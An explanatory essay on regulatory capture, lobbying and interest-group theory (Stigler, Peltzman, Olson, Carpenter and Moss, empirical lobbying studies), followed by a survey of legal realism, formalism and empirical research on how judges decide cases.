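The regulator chooses $50. The industry loses only a sixteenth of its maximum profit, so Stigler was nearly right here, but consumers have some influence. If they were angrier about prices, she would choose a lower price. Peltzman also inferred that regulators gain most from regulating industries whose unregulated price is far from this kind of compromise. These may be natural monopolies, such as railways and telephones, or very competitive trades, such as taxis and barbers.

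Gary Becker argued in *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (1983) that pressure for a transfer weakens as the transfer becomes more wasteful, because its beneficiaries have less to gain and its payers have more to lose. Becker called this waste *deadweight cost*, the part of the payers' loss that nobody receives. On GAO's figures, for example, sugar users lose about $1.30 or more for every dollar that producers gain. A law that corrects a market failure has an advantage, because its supporters stand to gain more than its opponents would lose.

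This suggests that competition between interest groups sometimes produces laws in the public interest. But Becker's result is only a tendency, so the remaining waste could still be large. It also depends on the payers noticing their losses, which is doubtful when each loses $3 to $10 a year.

### Threats and unlikely allies

In 1987 the law professor Fred McChesney argued that politicians can also collect money from an industry by threatening to pass a law that would harm it and then not passing it, which he called *rent extraction*. Suppose a legislator proposes a price cap that would cost the makers of metal presses $30 million. They would rather give $5 million to election campaigns to have the bill dropped in committee. Lobbyists in some American states call such proposals "milker bills".

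A study of enacted laws will miss this kind of deal. McChesney's account also makes campaign contributions harder to interpret, because the records look the same whether an industry is buying a favour or paying to be left alone. Organising can also leave an industry worse off, because it gives politicians somebody to collect from.

The economist Bruce Yandle pointed out in 1983 that interest groups often have more respectable allies. His example was laws in the American South against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported them for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because the laws shut down their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a public justification for the laws, which the bootleggers could not provide.

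The regulation requiring guards on metal presses could have a coalition like this, with safety campaigners as the Baptists and the large manufacturer as the bootlegger. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) describes Peltzman's real examples of rules that may do good overall but still weaken competition. Large firms can afford the tests that American regulators require for new drugs more easily than small firms can, and many small banks closed under the cost of the safety rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis.

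### Why legislators might want independent courts

In 1975 William Landes and Posner argued that politicians who sell laws benefit more from independent judges than from obedient ones. Statutes are hard to repeal because passing any legislation takes so much effort. But if judges did whatever the current legislature wanted, a new majority could undo an old bargain without repealing the statute, by having the judges reinterpret it.

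Suppose a law is worth $10 million a year to an industry. If it has a 50% chance of losing its effect each year, it will last two years on average and be worth about $20 million, ignoring interest. If the chance is 10%, it will last ten years on average and be worth about $100 million. Judges who enforce statutes as the original legislature understood them make laws last longer, which raises the price legislators can charge for them.

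Posner had described judicial independence more favourably the year before, arguing that interest groups find judges harder to influence than agencies because many judges have secure jobs, hear all kinds of cases and depend less on annual budget decisions. The two views are compatible if judges resist current lobbyists by enforcing what earlier lobbyists won. They conflict when a statute is unclear, because a judge then has to decide whether to read it as a deal between interest groups or as an attempt to serve the public.

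### Consent to the rules

Some public choice theorists still based their standard for good government on consent. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), Buchanan and Tullock asked which voting rules people would accept if they did not know what issues would come up or which side they would be on. Such a person would weigh the harm that other people's decisions may do to her against the time and effort of reaching agreement. Requiring a larger majority reduces that harm, and requiring unanimity eliminates it, but the effort rises steeply near unanimity because the last few people can hold out for more.

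She should choose the majority that minimizes the sum of these costs. That might be three quarters for taking people's property and much less for setting a park's opening hours, and one half has no special status.

Under simple majority rule, majorities can also exploit minorities by trading votes. Tullock illustrated this with farmers who vote on repairing local roads. Suppose each repair costs $1,000 but is worth only $600 to the farmer who uses the road, and 100 farmers share all the bills equally. If 51 of them agree to vote for one another's repairs, the total bill is $51,000, or $510 per farmer. Each member of the coalition gains $90, and each of the other 49 farmers loses $510.

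This is closer to Locke's theory than to Hume's, but Buchanan and Tullock do not take majority rule for granted. They want people to agree, ideally unanimously, on the voting rules. In their view, the sugar programme might be an acceptable drawback of good rules or a reason to change bad ones, but sugar users need not have agreed to the programme itself.

Almost nobody has agreed to a constitution, so this consent is mostly hypothetical, and Dworkin's objection applies to it. Requiring unanimity also favours whoever already has an advantage. If ending the sugar programme required everyone's agreement, the growers could demand compensation for giving it up, even if they had obtained it unfairly.

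### What the theory cannot explain

The people in Olson's argument care about their own gains and losses. Such people would hardly ever vote, because voting takes time and one vote almost never decides an election. Millions of people vote anyway, presumably out of duty, loyalty or conviction, and these motives may also affect how they vote. Posner reports Ronald Coase's suggestion that moral scruples matter more in politics than in markets, because a person who votes to exploit others can hardly avoid asking herself whether it is right.

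A defender of Olson can reply that duty gets people to the polling station but does not make them read about sugar quotas. This is plausible for sugar, but much less so for abortion or war, on which many people have strong opinions and nothing to gain financially.

Large groups also organise, and farmers, barbers, pharmacists and union members have all won favourable laws. Olson argued that successful large organisations also offer something only members can have, such as cheap insurance, or can make people join. Posner added that large groups have more votes, and that 10,000 members who give a dollar each raise as much as ten who give $1,000. But these explanations do not fit environmental campaigns very well, since many of their supporters get little in return. An industry with both money and votes can also lose. The American car industry had few firms and many workers, but failed to prevent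 rules on safety and emissions.

Deregulation was a bigger surprise, because soon after these theories became popular, the United States began to remove the controls on prices and entry that had protected airlines and truckers. Keeler (1984), in *Theories of regulation and the deregulation movement*, tried to reconcile this with Peltzman's model by arguing that a regulator who wants support may choose efficient policies when markets fail, and may give up a regulation once it becomes too wasteful. But he found little evidence that truckers wanted deregulation, and he admitted that a theory combining public and private interests might explain anything after the fact.

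Posner complained in 1974 that economists could fit the theory to almost any observation. The sugar programme illustrates the problem. Its losers include makers of sweets and chocolate, a fairly compact group with their own association. GAO cites an estimate that the programme reduces American production of chocolate and confectionery by 34%. If these firms had defeated the growers, Olson's argument would have explained it easily. Since the growers keep winning, we can say instead that the manufacturers pass most of the cost on to consumers and so have little reason to fight. That may be true, but GAO could not establish how much of the cost they pass on.

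Olson's argument is most convincing for little-known laws that have organised supporters but no organised opponents. It is much less useful for predicting who will win when two organised groups are in conflict or the public is paying attention. To test it in those cases, researchers would have to measure each side's stakes and level of organisation before they know the result.

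## How strongly do lobbying and capture shape law in practice?

Stigler tested his theory on three kinds of regulation. In 1962 he and Claire Friedland compared electricity prices in American states with and without price regulation, and found no evidence that regulation had made electricity cheaper. In his 1971 article he examined state weight limits for trucks in the early 1930s. He expected generous limits where many farmers owned trucks, and strict ones where railways carried freight over short distances, because trucks competed best with them on short trips. The limits broadly followed this pattern, even after he allowed for road quality. He also looked at when states began to license occupations, expecting large trades concentrated in cities to be licensed sooner because they could organise more easily.

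This evidence now looks weak. In *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, a collection of essays by Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, the legal scholar Cary Coglianese calls the 1971 analysis crude. Stigler ran only basic regressions and did not check whether his results held under reasonable changes to the method. He himself admitted to having just a "modicum" of evidence. The electricity result is also hard to interpret, because prices would have stayed the same either if the utilities had captured the regulators or if honest regulators had known too little about the utilities' costs to lower prices.

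Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist, has a more basic objection in the same collection. Stigler wrote in 1975 that we should deduce a policy's intended effects from its actual effects. Carpenter replies that a regulation can favour large, old firms even if nobody designed it to. For example, a drug agency that wants only to keep dangerous drugs off the market will have years of data on established companies and hardly any on new ones, so it will reasonably trust the established companies more and decide on their drugs faster. Carpenter and his colleagues found that this model fitted the behaviour of the American drug regulator much better than Stigler's. The companies that stood to gain most from the drug laws of 1938 and 1962 had fought both laws.

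### How the truckers lost

The deregulation of airlines and trucking also counts against Stigler's theory. Most airlines wanted to keep the federal controls that protected them, as did the trucking companies and the Teamsters, the drivers' union. Congress removed most of the controls anyway, for airlines in 1978 and for trucking in 1980.

Peltzman had worked on an earlier attempt that failed. In 1970–71, while working for President Nixon's economic advisers, he sat on a committee that was planning to let truckers and railways compete more freely. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, summoned everyone involved to the White House and told them that the plan had to be dropped, which it was. He said that most of the 435 representatives had a few truckers and a Teamsters branch in their districts, and that lobbying by these groups had frightened many members.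 In 1975 Ford, by then president, told an adviser that he wanted a deregulation bill on his desk within 18 months, and within five years Congress had enacted everything the old committee had proposed.

Peltzman thinks the existing system had become too expensive. High inflation made falling prices politically valuable, and the government was spending billions to cover the losses of a bankrupt railway it had taken over. He concedes that economists still have no good theory of why regulation begins or ends. He thinks industries usually resist new regulation but have a large say in how it works once it is imposed. This theory is more modest than Stigler's and fits the history better.

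### What would prove capture?

An industry's gains don't prove that it captured its regulator. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Carpenter and the historian David Moss proposed that anyone who alleges capture should say what the public interest requires, show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted, and show that the industry intended and caused the change.

The sugar programme shows how hard it is to prove capture. On GAO's figures, users lose more than producers gain, so most economists would say it is against the public interest, though someone who cares strongly about keeping farms in business might disagree. The growers certainly intend to keep the programme. But to prove that they caused it, we would have to show that legislators from beet-growing states wouldn't support it however little the growers spent, simply because so many of their voters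 depend on it.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish between strong and weak capture. If capture is strong, the public would be better off with no regulation at all. If it is weak, the industry has made the regulation worse, but the regulation still does more good than harm. On GAO's figures, the sugar programme would be a case of strong capture, if it is capture. The regulation on metal presses saves forty lives a year, so it would be a case of weak capture if the large manufacturer had insisted on a needlessly fast timetable to ruin its rivals.

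Stigler was mainly concerned with rules that keep out competitors. An industry may also get an agency to weaken or stop enforcing rules meant to restrain it, which Carpenter and Moss call *corrosive capture*. In a chapter of their book, James Kwak described *cultural capture*, which requires no bribes or job offers. Regulators come to see the world as the industry does because they admire its people, mix with them socially or think of themselves as members of the same profession.

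Cultural capture is plausible but very hard to tell apart from honest agreement. Karthik Ramanna, who teaches public policy at Oxford, points out that a regulator who is lenient with tobacco companies may just believe that adults should be free to smoke. Carpenter uses tobacco as a case where evidence of harm can establish the public interest, but a libertarian could accept all the medical evidence and still disagree with him about how much smokers' freedom is worth. Carpenter himself has come to doubt whether "capture" is a useful word, since critics tend to apply it to any policy that disappoints them.

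Most of the empirical research is about causation, which is difficult enough.

### Campaign money and votes

Donations were the obvious place to start measuring influence, because American law has required candidates to disclose them since the 1970s. Companies may not give to federal candidates directly, but their managers and shareholders can give through a *political action committee*, or PAC. Thomas Stratmann estimated that $3,000 from the sugar industry's PACs made a legislator almost certain to vote for the sugar programme. The House voted for the programme by 267 to 146 in 1985, and he calculated that it would have lost by 203 to 210 without the contributions.

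*Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) reports that the industry gave $192,000 in 1985 and received more than $5 billion over the next five years, or about $26,000 for every dollar it gave. If contributions earned returns like that, every industry would give more until the returns fell. Yet 40% of the 500 largest American companies had no PAC at all, and only 4% of PAC contributions to congressional candidates came close to the legal limit. Tullock had noticed the same puzzle in 1972.

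Ansolabehere and colleagues think campaign contributions buy very little. They surveyed nearly 40 studies of how contributions affect votes in Congress, and about three quarters of the estimates were statistically insignificant or had the wrong sign. They also analyzed the scores, from 0 to 100, that the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, gave House members between 1978 and 1994. An extra $60,000 from corporate PACs went with a rise of at most 2 points, compared with more than 30 points for replacing a Democrat with a Republican. When they compared the same legislator's votes at different times, the effect of money disappeared.

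They suggest that most donors contribute for the same reasons that people give to charity or go to political meetings. Some 21 million Americans contributed in the 2000 elections, giving about $115 each on average, and few of them can have expected a favour in return. Even a sample of 94 top executives gave only about 0.05% of their annual pay.

This is good evidence that companies don't routinely buy votes. It is weaker evidence that money has no effect on law, because a floor vote is the last stage of a long process. If a contribution persuades a committee chair to leave a proposal off the agenda, it won't show up in anyone's voting record.

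### What the donations leave out

Contributions are also a small part of what companies spend on politics. Bombardini and Trebbi (2019), in *Empirical Models of Lobbying*, put spending on federal lobbying at $3–3.5 billion a year, while PACs gave candidates $200–250 million. They also argue that an industry's voters may be worth more to politicians than its money. In 2000, farm businesses received $22 billion in subsidies after their PACs had contributed $3.7 million, a return of about $6,000 per dollar. But about 4 million voters had ties to farming. If each vote was worth $400, roughly what a candidate might have to spend to win one, the industry offered politicians about $1.6 billion in votes and money, and the return falls to less than $14 per dollar.

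Six years later the same economists, Bombardini and Trebbi (2025), tried to add up everything that large companies do to influence politics. *The Political Power of Firms* covers 716 companies that had been in the S&P 500 stock index, using data from 2015 and 2016. It counts campaign contributions, lobbying, politically motivated gifts to charity, the hiring of former officials and the value of employees' votes. The total averaged about $7 million per company, or 0.05% of revenue. That is tiny compared with what these companies spend on advertising or research, but not far from what they typically pay their chief executives.

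The largest item in this total was the employees' votes, and it is questionable whether these should count as corporate power at all. A legislator who protects a factory because thousands of her constituents work there is doing roughly what electoral consent requires of her. The case for counting them is stronger if the company has told its workers that they will lose their jobs unless they vote the way it wants, and one survey of the 2014 elections suggests that such warnings are effective.

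The total also leaves out threats and spending by groups that do not disclose their donors. If a company tells a senator that it will finance her opponent unless she drops a bill, and she drops it, the company has spent nothing. Researchers will therefore find less money when such threats are more credible.

### The revolving door

Some of the most convincing evidence concerns the revolving door, the movement of people between government and the companies that deal with it. Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen (2012) studied lobbyists who had worked for a US senator and found that their income fell immediately by about a quarter when the senator left Congress. The lobbyists still knew as much about tax law or drug patents as before, so clients must have been paying partly for access to the senator.

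Marianne Bertrand and two colleagues similarly found in 2014 that when a politician moved to a committee with unrelated business, lobbyists connected to her tended to start lobbying on the new subject. Clients also paid lobbyists for expertise, but they paid more for connections.

These studies show what clients are willing to pay for. They don't show that the clients got the laws they wanted, and a company might well overpay for a famous name. Logan Emery and Mara Faccio come closer to measuring results. Bombardini and Trebbi's 2025 review reports their finding that when an official left a federal agency for a company, the number and value of the company's contracts with that agency almost doubled in the following year. Part of this very large increase may be because companies hire former officials when they are already planning to bid for more contracts, or because former officials write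 better bids.

Officials may also behave differently before they leave. An inspector who wants a job in the industry has a reason to go easy on it, but she may also enforce the rules strictly to show that she understands them well enough to be worth hiring.

### Does lobbying change what passes?

In 2009 Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues published a study of 98 issues that lobbyists were working on in Washington. They found the issues by asking a random selection of lobbyists what they had recently worked on, and followed each issue for four years. Policy did not change at all on about six in ten of the issues, but when it did change, it often changed a lot. The side with more money did not reliably win.

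Many of the lobbyists on those unchanged issues got what they wanted, which was no change. A company with a tax exemption will usually lobby to keep it, and if it succeeds, the law looks the same as if nobody had threatened the exemption. The sugar growers have won this way many times. The study also covered only issues that somebody was lobbying about. According to the study, lobbying as a whole reflected the concerns of the well-off, so problems that mainly affect poor people were less likely to be among the 98.

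Karam Kang (2016) tried to estimate how much lobbying affects a bill's chances. She used software to pick out 538 energy policies from the bills of a single Congress, and sorted the companies that lobbied on them into four coalitions: coal, oil and gas, nuclear, and renewables. Overall, 8% of the policies became law, compared with 1% of those that no one lobbied on and 24% of those that two or more coalitions lobbied on.

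That probably overstates the effect of lobbying, since companies don't waste money on proposals that have no chance. Kang modeled how the coalitions chose where to spend, and estimated that, compared with no lobbying at all, their spending changed a policy's chance of passing by less than half a percentage point. It was still profitable, because she estimated that the average policy was worth over $500 million to the companies concerned. At that value, even a tenth of a percentage point is worth $500,000. Bombardini and Trebbi suspect in their 2019 review that something is wrong with the model, since it implies that spending has almost no effect even when nobody is lobbying on the other side. But it still seems right that lobbying can be a good investment for a company while changing very few laws.

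Lobbyists spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them. If we compare the votes of legislators who met many lobbyists with the votes of those who met few, we will therefore overestimate how many minds the lobbyists changed. We may also miss the help that lobbyists gave to friendly legislators, who have limited time and staff. A legislator who receives a draft amendment, a list of wavering colleagues and figures on jobs in their districts can do far more for the cause than she could alone, even though her own vote stays the same.

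### Who writes the words?

The text of some laws can be traced to an interest group. In 2019 reporters from *USA Today*, the *Arizona Republic* and the Center for Public Integrity compared state bills with model bills, ready-made texts that outside groups write for legislators to introduce. They found that over eight years legislators had copied at least 10,000 bills almost entirely from such models, and more than 2,100 of those bills became law. The models came from industries and from both conservative and liberal groups. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez found in 2014 that business-backed model bills were most popular with legislators who had little time and few staff.

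Copied text is unusually direct evidence that an outside group shaped a law. But a legislator may copy a bill because it does what she already wanted, and without it she might have written a clumsier version herself.

Agencies make far more law than legislatures do, and the evidence that money matters is stronger for agencies. Before an American agency issues a regulation, it normally has to publish a draft and consider public comments. In *Inequality in Administrative Democracy*, Daniel Carpenter and seven colleagues analysed more than 260,000 comments on the regulations that followed the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American law passed in response to the 2008 financial crisis. They measured an organisation's success by looking for phrases of at least ten words that appeared in its comment and in the final regulation, but not in the draft.

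Wealthier organisations commented more often, and their words were more likely to end up in the final document. Organisations with more members had no such advantage. Expertise seems to have been the most important reason for the wealthy organisations' success. Their comments were full of legal citations and technical terms, which made them easier for agencies to use. Their campaign contributions explained little of their success.

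The measure has weaknesses. The agency and the commenter might both have copied a phrase from somewhere else. The measure also counts text in the regulation's introduction, where an agency discusses the comments it received and may repeat a concern without doing much about it. In an earlier study of thousands of comments to the Securities and Exchange Commission, Steven Rashin, one of the eight researchers, had found that an organisation's resources did not predict whether it got the changes it wanted. Good arguments can sometimes make up for a lack of money. One of the five highest-scoring comments came from Occupy the SEC, an activist group that wanted restrictions on banks' investments to cover their top employees' investments too, and the agency agreed.

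Companies can also get other people to speak for them. Bertrand and colleagues (2021) found that when a company's charitable foundation gave money to a non-profit, the non-profit became 76% more likely to comment on the same regulations as the company. When AT&T wanted to merge with T-Mobile, one of the comments came from a homeless shelter in Louisiana that had received a grant from AT&T's foundation. In New Orleans, consultants for the energy company Entergy hired actors to pose as supporters of a new power plant at two city council meetings. The council approved the plant and later fined Entergy $5 million. This sort of deception undermines consent more directly than ordinary lobbying does, because officials who want to follow public opinion will follow the company's instead.

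### Useful information

Another, more innocent explanation for the success of expert comments is that some of them were right. Politicians and officials need information. More than 19,000 bills and resolutions came before Congress in 2023 and 2024, and a typical member has about 15 staff to help understand them. The Congressional Research Service, which gives members neutral advice, had a budget of $134 million in 2023, while clients spent over $4 billion on lobbying.

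A company that makes industrial presses probably knows better than any official how quickly a guard can stop a machine. If its engineer explains that a proposed design would jam and tempt workers to remove it, the regulation may improve, even though the company sent her to protect its profits. She is less likely to mention a cheaper design that only a rival makes. A sensible official will allow for this bias, and outright lies are risky because the lobbyist who brought her has a reputation to protect. But the workers may have no engineer paid to speak for them.

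Garlick, Junk and Brown (2025) conclude in *How Lobbying Matters* that lobbying can both harm and benefit democratic representation. They write that political scientists struggled for decades to show that lobbying had any systematic influence, and that better data and methods have made this possible only in the last ten years or so. In their account, lobbyists get results by exchanging money for access and influence, by giving officials information that changes their minds, and by mobilising citizens or other groups. Only the exchange of money fits the popular image of lobbying, and mobilisation is sometimes ordinary democratic participation.

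### How much harm does it do?

The closest thing to an overall estimate of how much worse off lobbying leaves the public comes from Federico Huneeus and In Song Kim. When the membership of congressional committees changes, some companies' local senators suddenly become more useful to them. Huneeus and Kim used these changes to estimate that a 10% increase in a company's lobbying raises its revenue by 3%. They then modeled the whole economy, assuming that lobbying lets less productive companies grow at the expense of more productive ones. In the 2019 version of their paper, they estimated that lobbying reduced American productivity by 22%.

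This is a surprisingly large figure for something that only about one in ten publicly traded companies did in 2017. It depends heavily on the model, and it is hard to check against particular cases because Huneeus and Kim do not identify which laws did the damage. Bombardini and Trebbi describe the paper in their 2019 review but regard the total cost of lobbying as one of the main open questions in the field. Researchers would need to know which laws Congress and the agencies would have made without any lobbying. They would have to account for the good laws that lobbyists helped to write and the reforms that nobody proposed.

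Researchers also disagree about whose preferences become law. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page reported in 2014 that average Americans have almost no influence on policy once one accounts for the wishes of the affluent and of organised groups. Their critics reply that average and affluent Americans agree so often that both usually get the same results. If the critics are right, most people often get laws they want, but this may be because richer people want them too.

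## Do judges apply law or choose policy?

Organised groups may get a provision into a statute, but a judge may later have to decide what it means. Landes and Posner's theory that politicians benefit from independent courts assumes that judges enforce a law as its makers understood it. If judges mostly choose the result they prefer and then find a rule to support it, legislators can't be sure of delivering what they promised those groups, and voters can't be sure of getting what they voted for.

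*Formalism* is the view that judges decide cases by applying legal rules, without regard to policy or sympathy. In the simplest case, a judge reasons by syllogism: presses must have guards, this press has none, so its owner has broken the law. Christopher Columbus Langdell, who became dean of Harvard Law School in 1870, taught that law was a science with a few basic principles, which students could find in past cases and apply to new ones. Few judges may ever have believed this completely. The legal scholar Brian Tamanaha found many nineteenth-century judges and lawyers admitting that judges make law. But judges still like to describe their work in formalist terms. At his confirmation hearing in 2005, Chief Justice John Roberts compared judges to umpires, who apply the rules but do not make them.

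### The realist attack

The legal realists rejected this picture. They admired Oliver Wendell Holmes, who in "The Path of the Law" (1897) advised anyone who wanted to know the law, as distinct from morality, to look at it as a "bad man" does. A bad man has no interest in axioms but wants to know whether a court will make him pay, so Holmes described the law as "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact".

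Holmes was on the Supreme Court when it decided *Lochner v. New York* in 1905. New York had limited bakers to ten hours' work a day and sixty a week. Five of the nine justices struck down the limit because they thought it violated a freedom of contract, which they found in the Fourteenth Amendment's protection of liberty. Holmes wrote in dissent that "general propositions do not decide concrete cases", and that the majority had relied on an economic theory which much of the country rejected. The Court had already allowed laws against Sunday trading and high interest rates, which also restrict contracts, so "liberty" could not by itself explain why this law had to be struck down.

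Holmes wanted judges to defer to the legislature, which is attractive if the statute expressed what the majority wanted. The legal historian David Bernstein has argued that unionised bakers supported the limit on working hours partly to hurt small bakeries run by recent immigrants. If he is right, the judges were choosing between their own economic theory and a law that an interest group had lobbied for.

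In "Transcendental Nonsense and the Functional Approach" (1935), Felix Cohen attacked the concepts that judges reason with. He pointed out that courts stopped firms from copying a rival's brand name on the grounds that the name was valuable and therefore the rival's property. This reasoning was circular, because much of the value came from the legal protection. A name that anyone may copy is worth much less. Cohen thought judges should have asked whether protecting brands did the public more good than harm, and that the word "property" let them avoid the question. He did not say that the protection was wrong.

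Jerome Frank thought other realists paid too much attention to appeals. Most cases go no further than a trial court, where the result often depends on which witness the judge or jury believes, so even perfectly clear rules would not make decisions predictable. In *Law and the Modern Mind* (1930), he argued that judges tend to reach a conclusion before looking for reasons, and that their personalities strongly affect the conclusion.

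Random assignment of cases makes part of this question testable. In *Early Career Citations Capture Judicial Idiosyncrasies and Predict Judgments*, Mahari and Lera (2024) examined 112,312 civil suits in federal trial courts, confirmed that the courts had assigned them at random, and found that judges' biographies help predict their decisions. So it matters which judge hears a case. Personality may not be the reason, since judges with different backgrounds may also sincerely disagree about the law.

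### Llewellyn's canons

Courts interpret statutes with the help of canons, which are traditional maxims about how to read them. In 1950 Karl Llewellyn listed 28 canons and set against each one another that pointed the other way. Here are two of his pairs:

- "A statute cannot go beyond its text", but "to effect its purpose a statute may be implemented beyond its text".
- "If language is plain and unambiguous it must be given effect", but "not when literal interpretation would lead to absurd or mischievous consequences".

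In Church of the Holy Trinity v. United States (1892), the Supreme Court put a statute's purpose above its wording. In 1885 Congress had made it illegal to bring a foreigner to the United States under a contract to perform "labor or service of any kind". Holy Trinity Church in New York then hired an English clergyman as its rector. The statute had exceptions for actors, artists, lecturers, singers and domestic servants, but none for clergymen. The lower court held that the church had broken the law, since preaching is plainly a service. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. It admitted that the contract fell within the letter of the statute, but concluded that Congress had meant to keep out cheap manual labour and could not have meant to keep out ministers.

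Justice Antonin Scalia later objected that most of Llewellyn's pairs do not really conflict. In his view, "follow the plain words unless the result is absurd" is one rule with an exception. This is a fair point about the list, but a judge still has to decide whether fining a church for hiring a rector is absurd or merely unwise. Llewellyn thought judges were constrained, and that experienced lawyers could predict appeals fairly well because they knew what judges would find sensible in a given kind of dispute.

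### Hale on free contracts

The *Lochner* majority assumed that a baker and his employer were free until New York interfered. In 1923 the lawyer and economist Robert Hale argued in "Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State" that the state had been involved all along:

1. A man who owns nothing needs food, but all the food around him belongs to other people. If he takes some without permission, the police will stop him.
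2. The owners may refuse to let him have any unless he pays.
3. He can't grow his own, because the law also lets landowners keep him off their land.
4. He therefore needs wages, and has to accept terms from somebody who owns enough to pay them.
5. The employer's power over him depends on property law, since without it he could eat without taking the job.

Workers also have power over employers, because the law lets them refuse to work and a factory is worth little without workers. In Hale's view, each side coerces the other, and the wage depends on how much each can hurt the other by refusing to deal. The law strongly influences how much harm each side can do, because it settles who owns what, whether workers may strike together and how firms may respond. A limit on working hours therefore changes a distribution of power that the state already enforces.

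Many people will think Hale stretches the word "coercion". The philosopher Robert Nozick held that whether a proposal is a threat depends on what would normally happen to the person otherwise, or on what morally ought to happen. A bakery that offers a hungry man a job has improved his position. Hale's defenders can reply that property law partly determines the man's position before the offer, and that the two sides disagree about whether that law is fair.

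Hale's argument still holds without the word "coercion", but it then supports a weaker conclusion than some of its admirers want. Every society needs rules about who may use scarce things, and any set of rules will benefit some people more than others. Competition between employers also limits how much any one of them can demand. Hale did not think that coercion was always wrong. He showed that a worker may freely sign a contract without having agreed to the laws that made its terms the best he could get.

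### What the realists claimed, and Hart's reply

The realists exaggerated and often disagreed with each other, which made them easy to caricature. The philosopher Brian Leiter has reconstructed their position as two claims. The first, called *indeterminacy*, is that the accepted legal materials often fail to justify one result over another in the kind of case that reaches an appeal court. The second is that judges in such cases respond mainly to what seems fair or sensible on the facts, and much less to the rules they cite. The second claim does not follow from the first, because a judge who finds no answer in the law could decide at random.

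Leiter cites the realist Herman Oliphant's study of promises not to compete. Judges' opinions gave conflicting rules about whether such promises were binding, but courts usually enforced them against people who had sold a business and not against employees who had left a job. This distinction is reasonable, and a lawyer who knew about it could predict the results better than one who had studied only the stated rules. Most realists expected judges to behave in regular ways like this, though Frank was an exception.

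H. L. A. Hart gave the standard reply to scepticism about rules in *The Concept of Law* (1961). He argued that general words have a *core* of settled meaning and a *penumbra* of doubtful cases. A rule against vehicles in a park clearly applies to a car, but it is unclear whether it applies to roller skates. Hart agreed that judges must choose in the penumbra, but he thought that rules settle most of what people do, usually without anyone going to court.

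He also argued that law can't consist only of predictions about judges. A judge who wonders what the law requires is not trying to predict her own decision, and it takes rules to make someone a judge. These are good objections to Holmes's remark as a definition of law, but Leiter thinks the realists were mostly describing how courts decide disputed cases, which is compatible with Hart's view. On that reading, the realists differ from Hart mainly about how large the penumbra is. Critical legal scholars later made much more radical claims about the penumbra.

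### Votes and parties

Appeals are a poor sample of the law as a whole, because people tend to settle or never quarrel when the law is clear. For example, a manufacturer whose press has no guard will probably pay the injured worker, while one who has fitted a warning light may think it worth going to court. The Supreme Court's cases are even less typical. It chooses about sixty a year from several thousand petitions, often because lower courts have disagreed.

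The political scientists Jeffrey Segal and Harold Spaeth argue that Supreme Court justices vote according to their policy preferences, a theory they call the *attitudinal model*. The justices have jobs for life and no higher court can overrule them, so little stops them from doing this. In 1989 Segal and Albert Cover scored nominees' ideology using newspaper editorials written before they joined the Court, because inferring it from their votes and then using it to explain those votes would be circular. The scores had a 0.80 correlation with how often the justices later voted for the liberal side in civil liberties cases, where 1 would be a perfect match. The scores later proved less useful for economic cases and for justices appointed before the 1950s.

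In another test, Theodore Ruger and colleagues tried to predict the Court's decisions in its 2002 term. A statistical model that used six simple facts about each case, such as its subject and which appeals court it came from, got 75% of the results right, while legal experts got 59%. The model had no information about the legal arguments. Its score is less impressive because the Court reverses most of the decisions it reviews, so always guessing "reverse" would have done fairly well.

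The justices also often agree. In the term that ended in mid-2025, about four in ten of their decisions were unanimous, although Democratic presidents had appointed three of the justices and Republican presidents the other six. If only ideology mattered, they should have split more often. Unanimity does not prove that the law decided these cases, since liberals and conservatives sometimes want the same outcome. But it seems unlikely that they wanted the same outcome in every dispute over a filing deadline or the wording of a tax statute.

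Ideology has a smaller effect in the federal appeals courts, which must follow the Supreme Court and hear most appeals brought to them. Cass Sunstein and three colleagues found in 2006 that Democratic appointees voted for the liberal side about 12 percentage points more often than Republican appointees in a range of controversial areas, with no clear difference in criminal appeals. *Judges Judging Judges* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2024) analysed over 400,000 cases from 1985 to 2020 and found that, in cases that set precedents, panels of Democratic judges were 6.9 percentage points more likely to reverse a Republican trial judge than a Democratic one. Such effects have grown over the last two decades. They matter to anyone with an appeal, but they are too small to suggest that party decides most appeals.

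### The war crimes experiment

Records of real cases can't easily show why judges vote as they do, because the cases differ in so many ways. In *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 32 American federal judges the same case to decide, varying only two details. The judges spent up to 55 minutes reading briefs and other documents, then wrote short reasons for their decisions.

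The case was a fictional appeal to the international court for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia, closely modelled on a real one. According to the study's *Online Appendix*, a general had sent ammunition, fuel and officers to an allied army in Bosnia, knowing that it was killing civilians. The trial court had sentenced him to 27 years for aiding and abetting the army's crimes. Everybody agreed that he had not specifically directed his help at the crimes, and the only question was whether the law required him to have done so to be guilty.

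Some judges read about Ante Horvat, a Croat who deeply regretted the bloodshed and later worked on a reconciliation commission. Others read about Borislav Vuković, a Serb who regretted only "that too few of Serbia's enemies died". These differences had no legal bearing on guilt. Each judge also received one of two precedents, both fairly weak. In one, the appeal court had said that help must be "specifically directed" at a crime, but only in passing. In the other, it had rejected that requirement after a long discussion, but the case concerned a commander who had helped his own army.

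The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, but they upheld Vuković's conviction 45 percentage points more often than Horvat's. Only 7 of the 17 judges who had Horvat's case upheld his conviction. Law professors had expected the precedent to matter more than the defendant. Some judges, including two in Horvat's case and one in Vuković's, seem to have entered the opposite of what they meant, but correcting those three would narrow the gap only slightly.

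The judges discussed policy, the statute and the precedent in their reasons, and often reached opposite conclusions. None mentioned the defendant's character. In Horvat's case, one judge wrote that the passage about specific direction "directs that the answer be yes", and acquitted him. Another dismissed the same passage as "dicta", a remark the earlier court did not need for its decision, and upheld the conviction. This fits Llewellyn's view that judges can read the same precedent in opposing ways.

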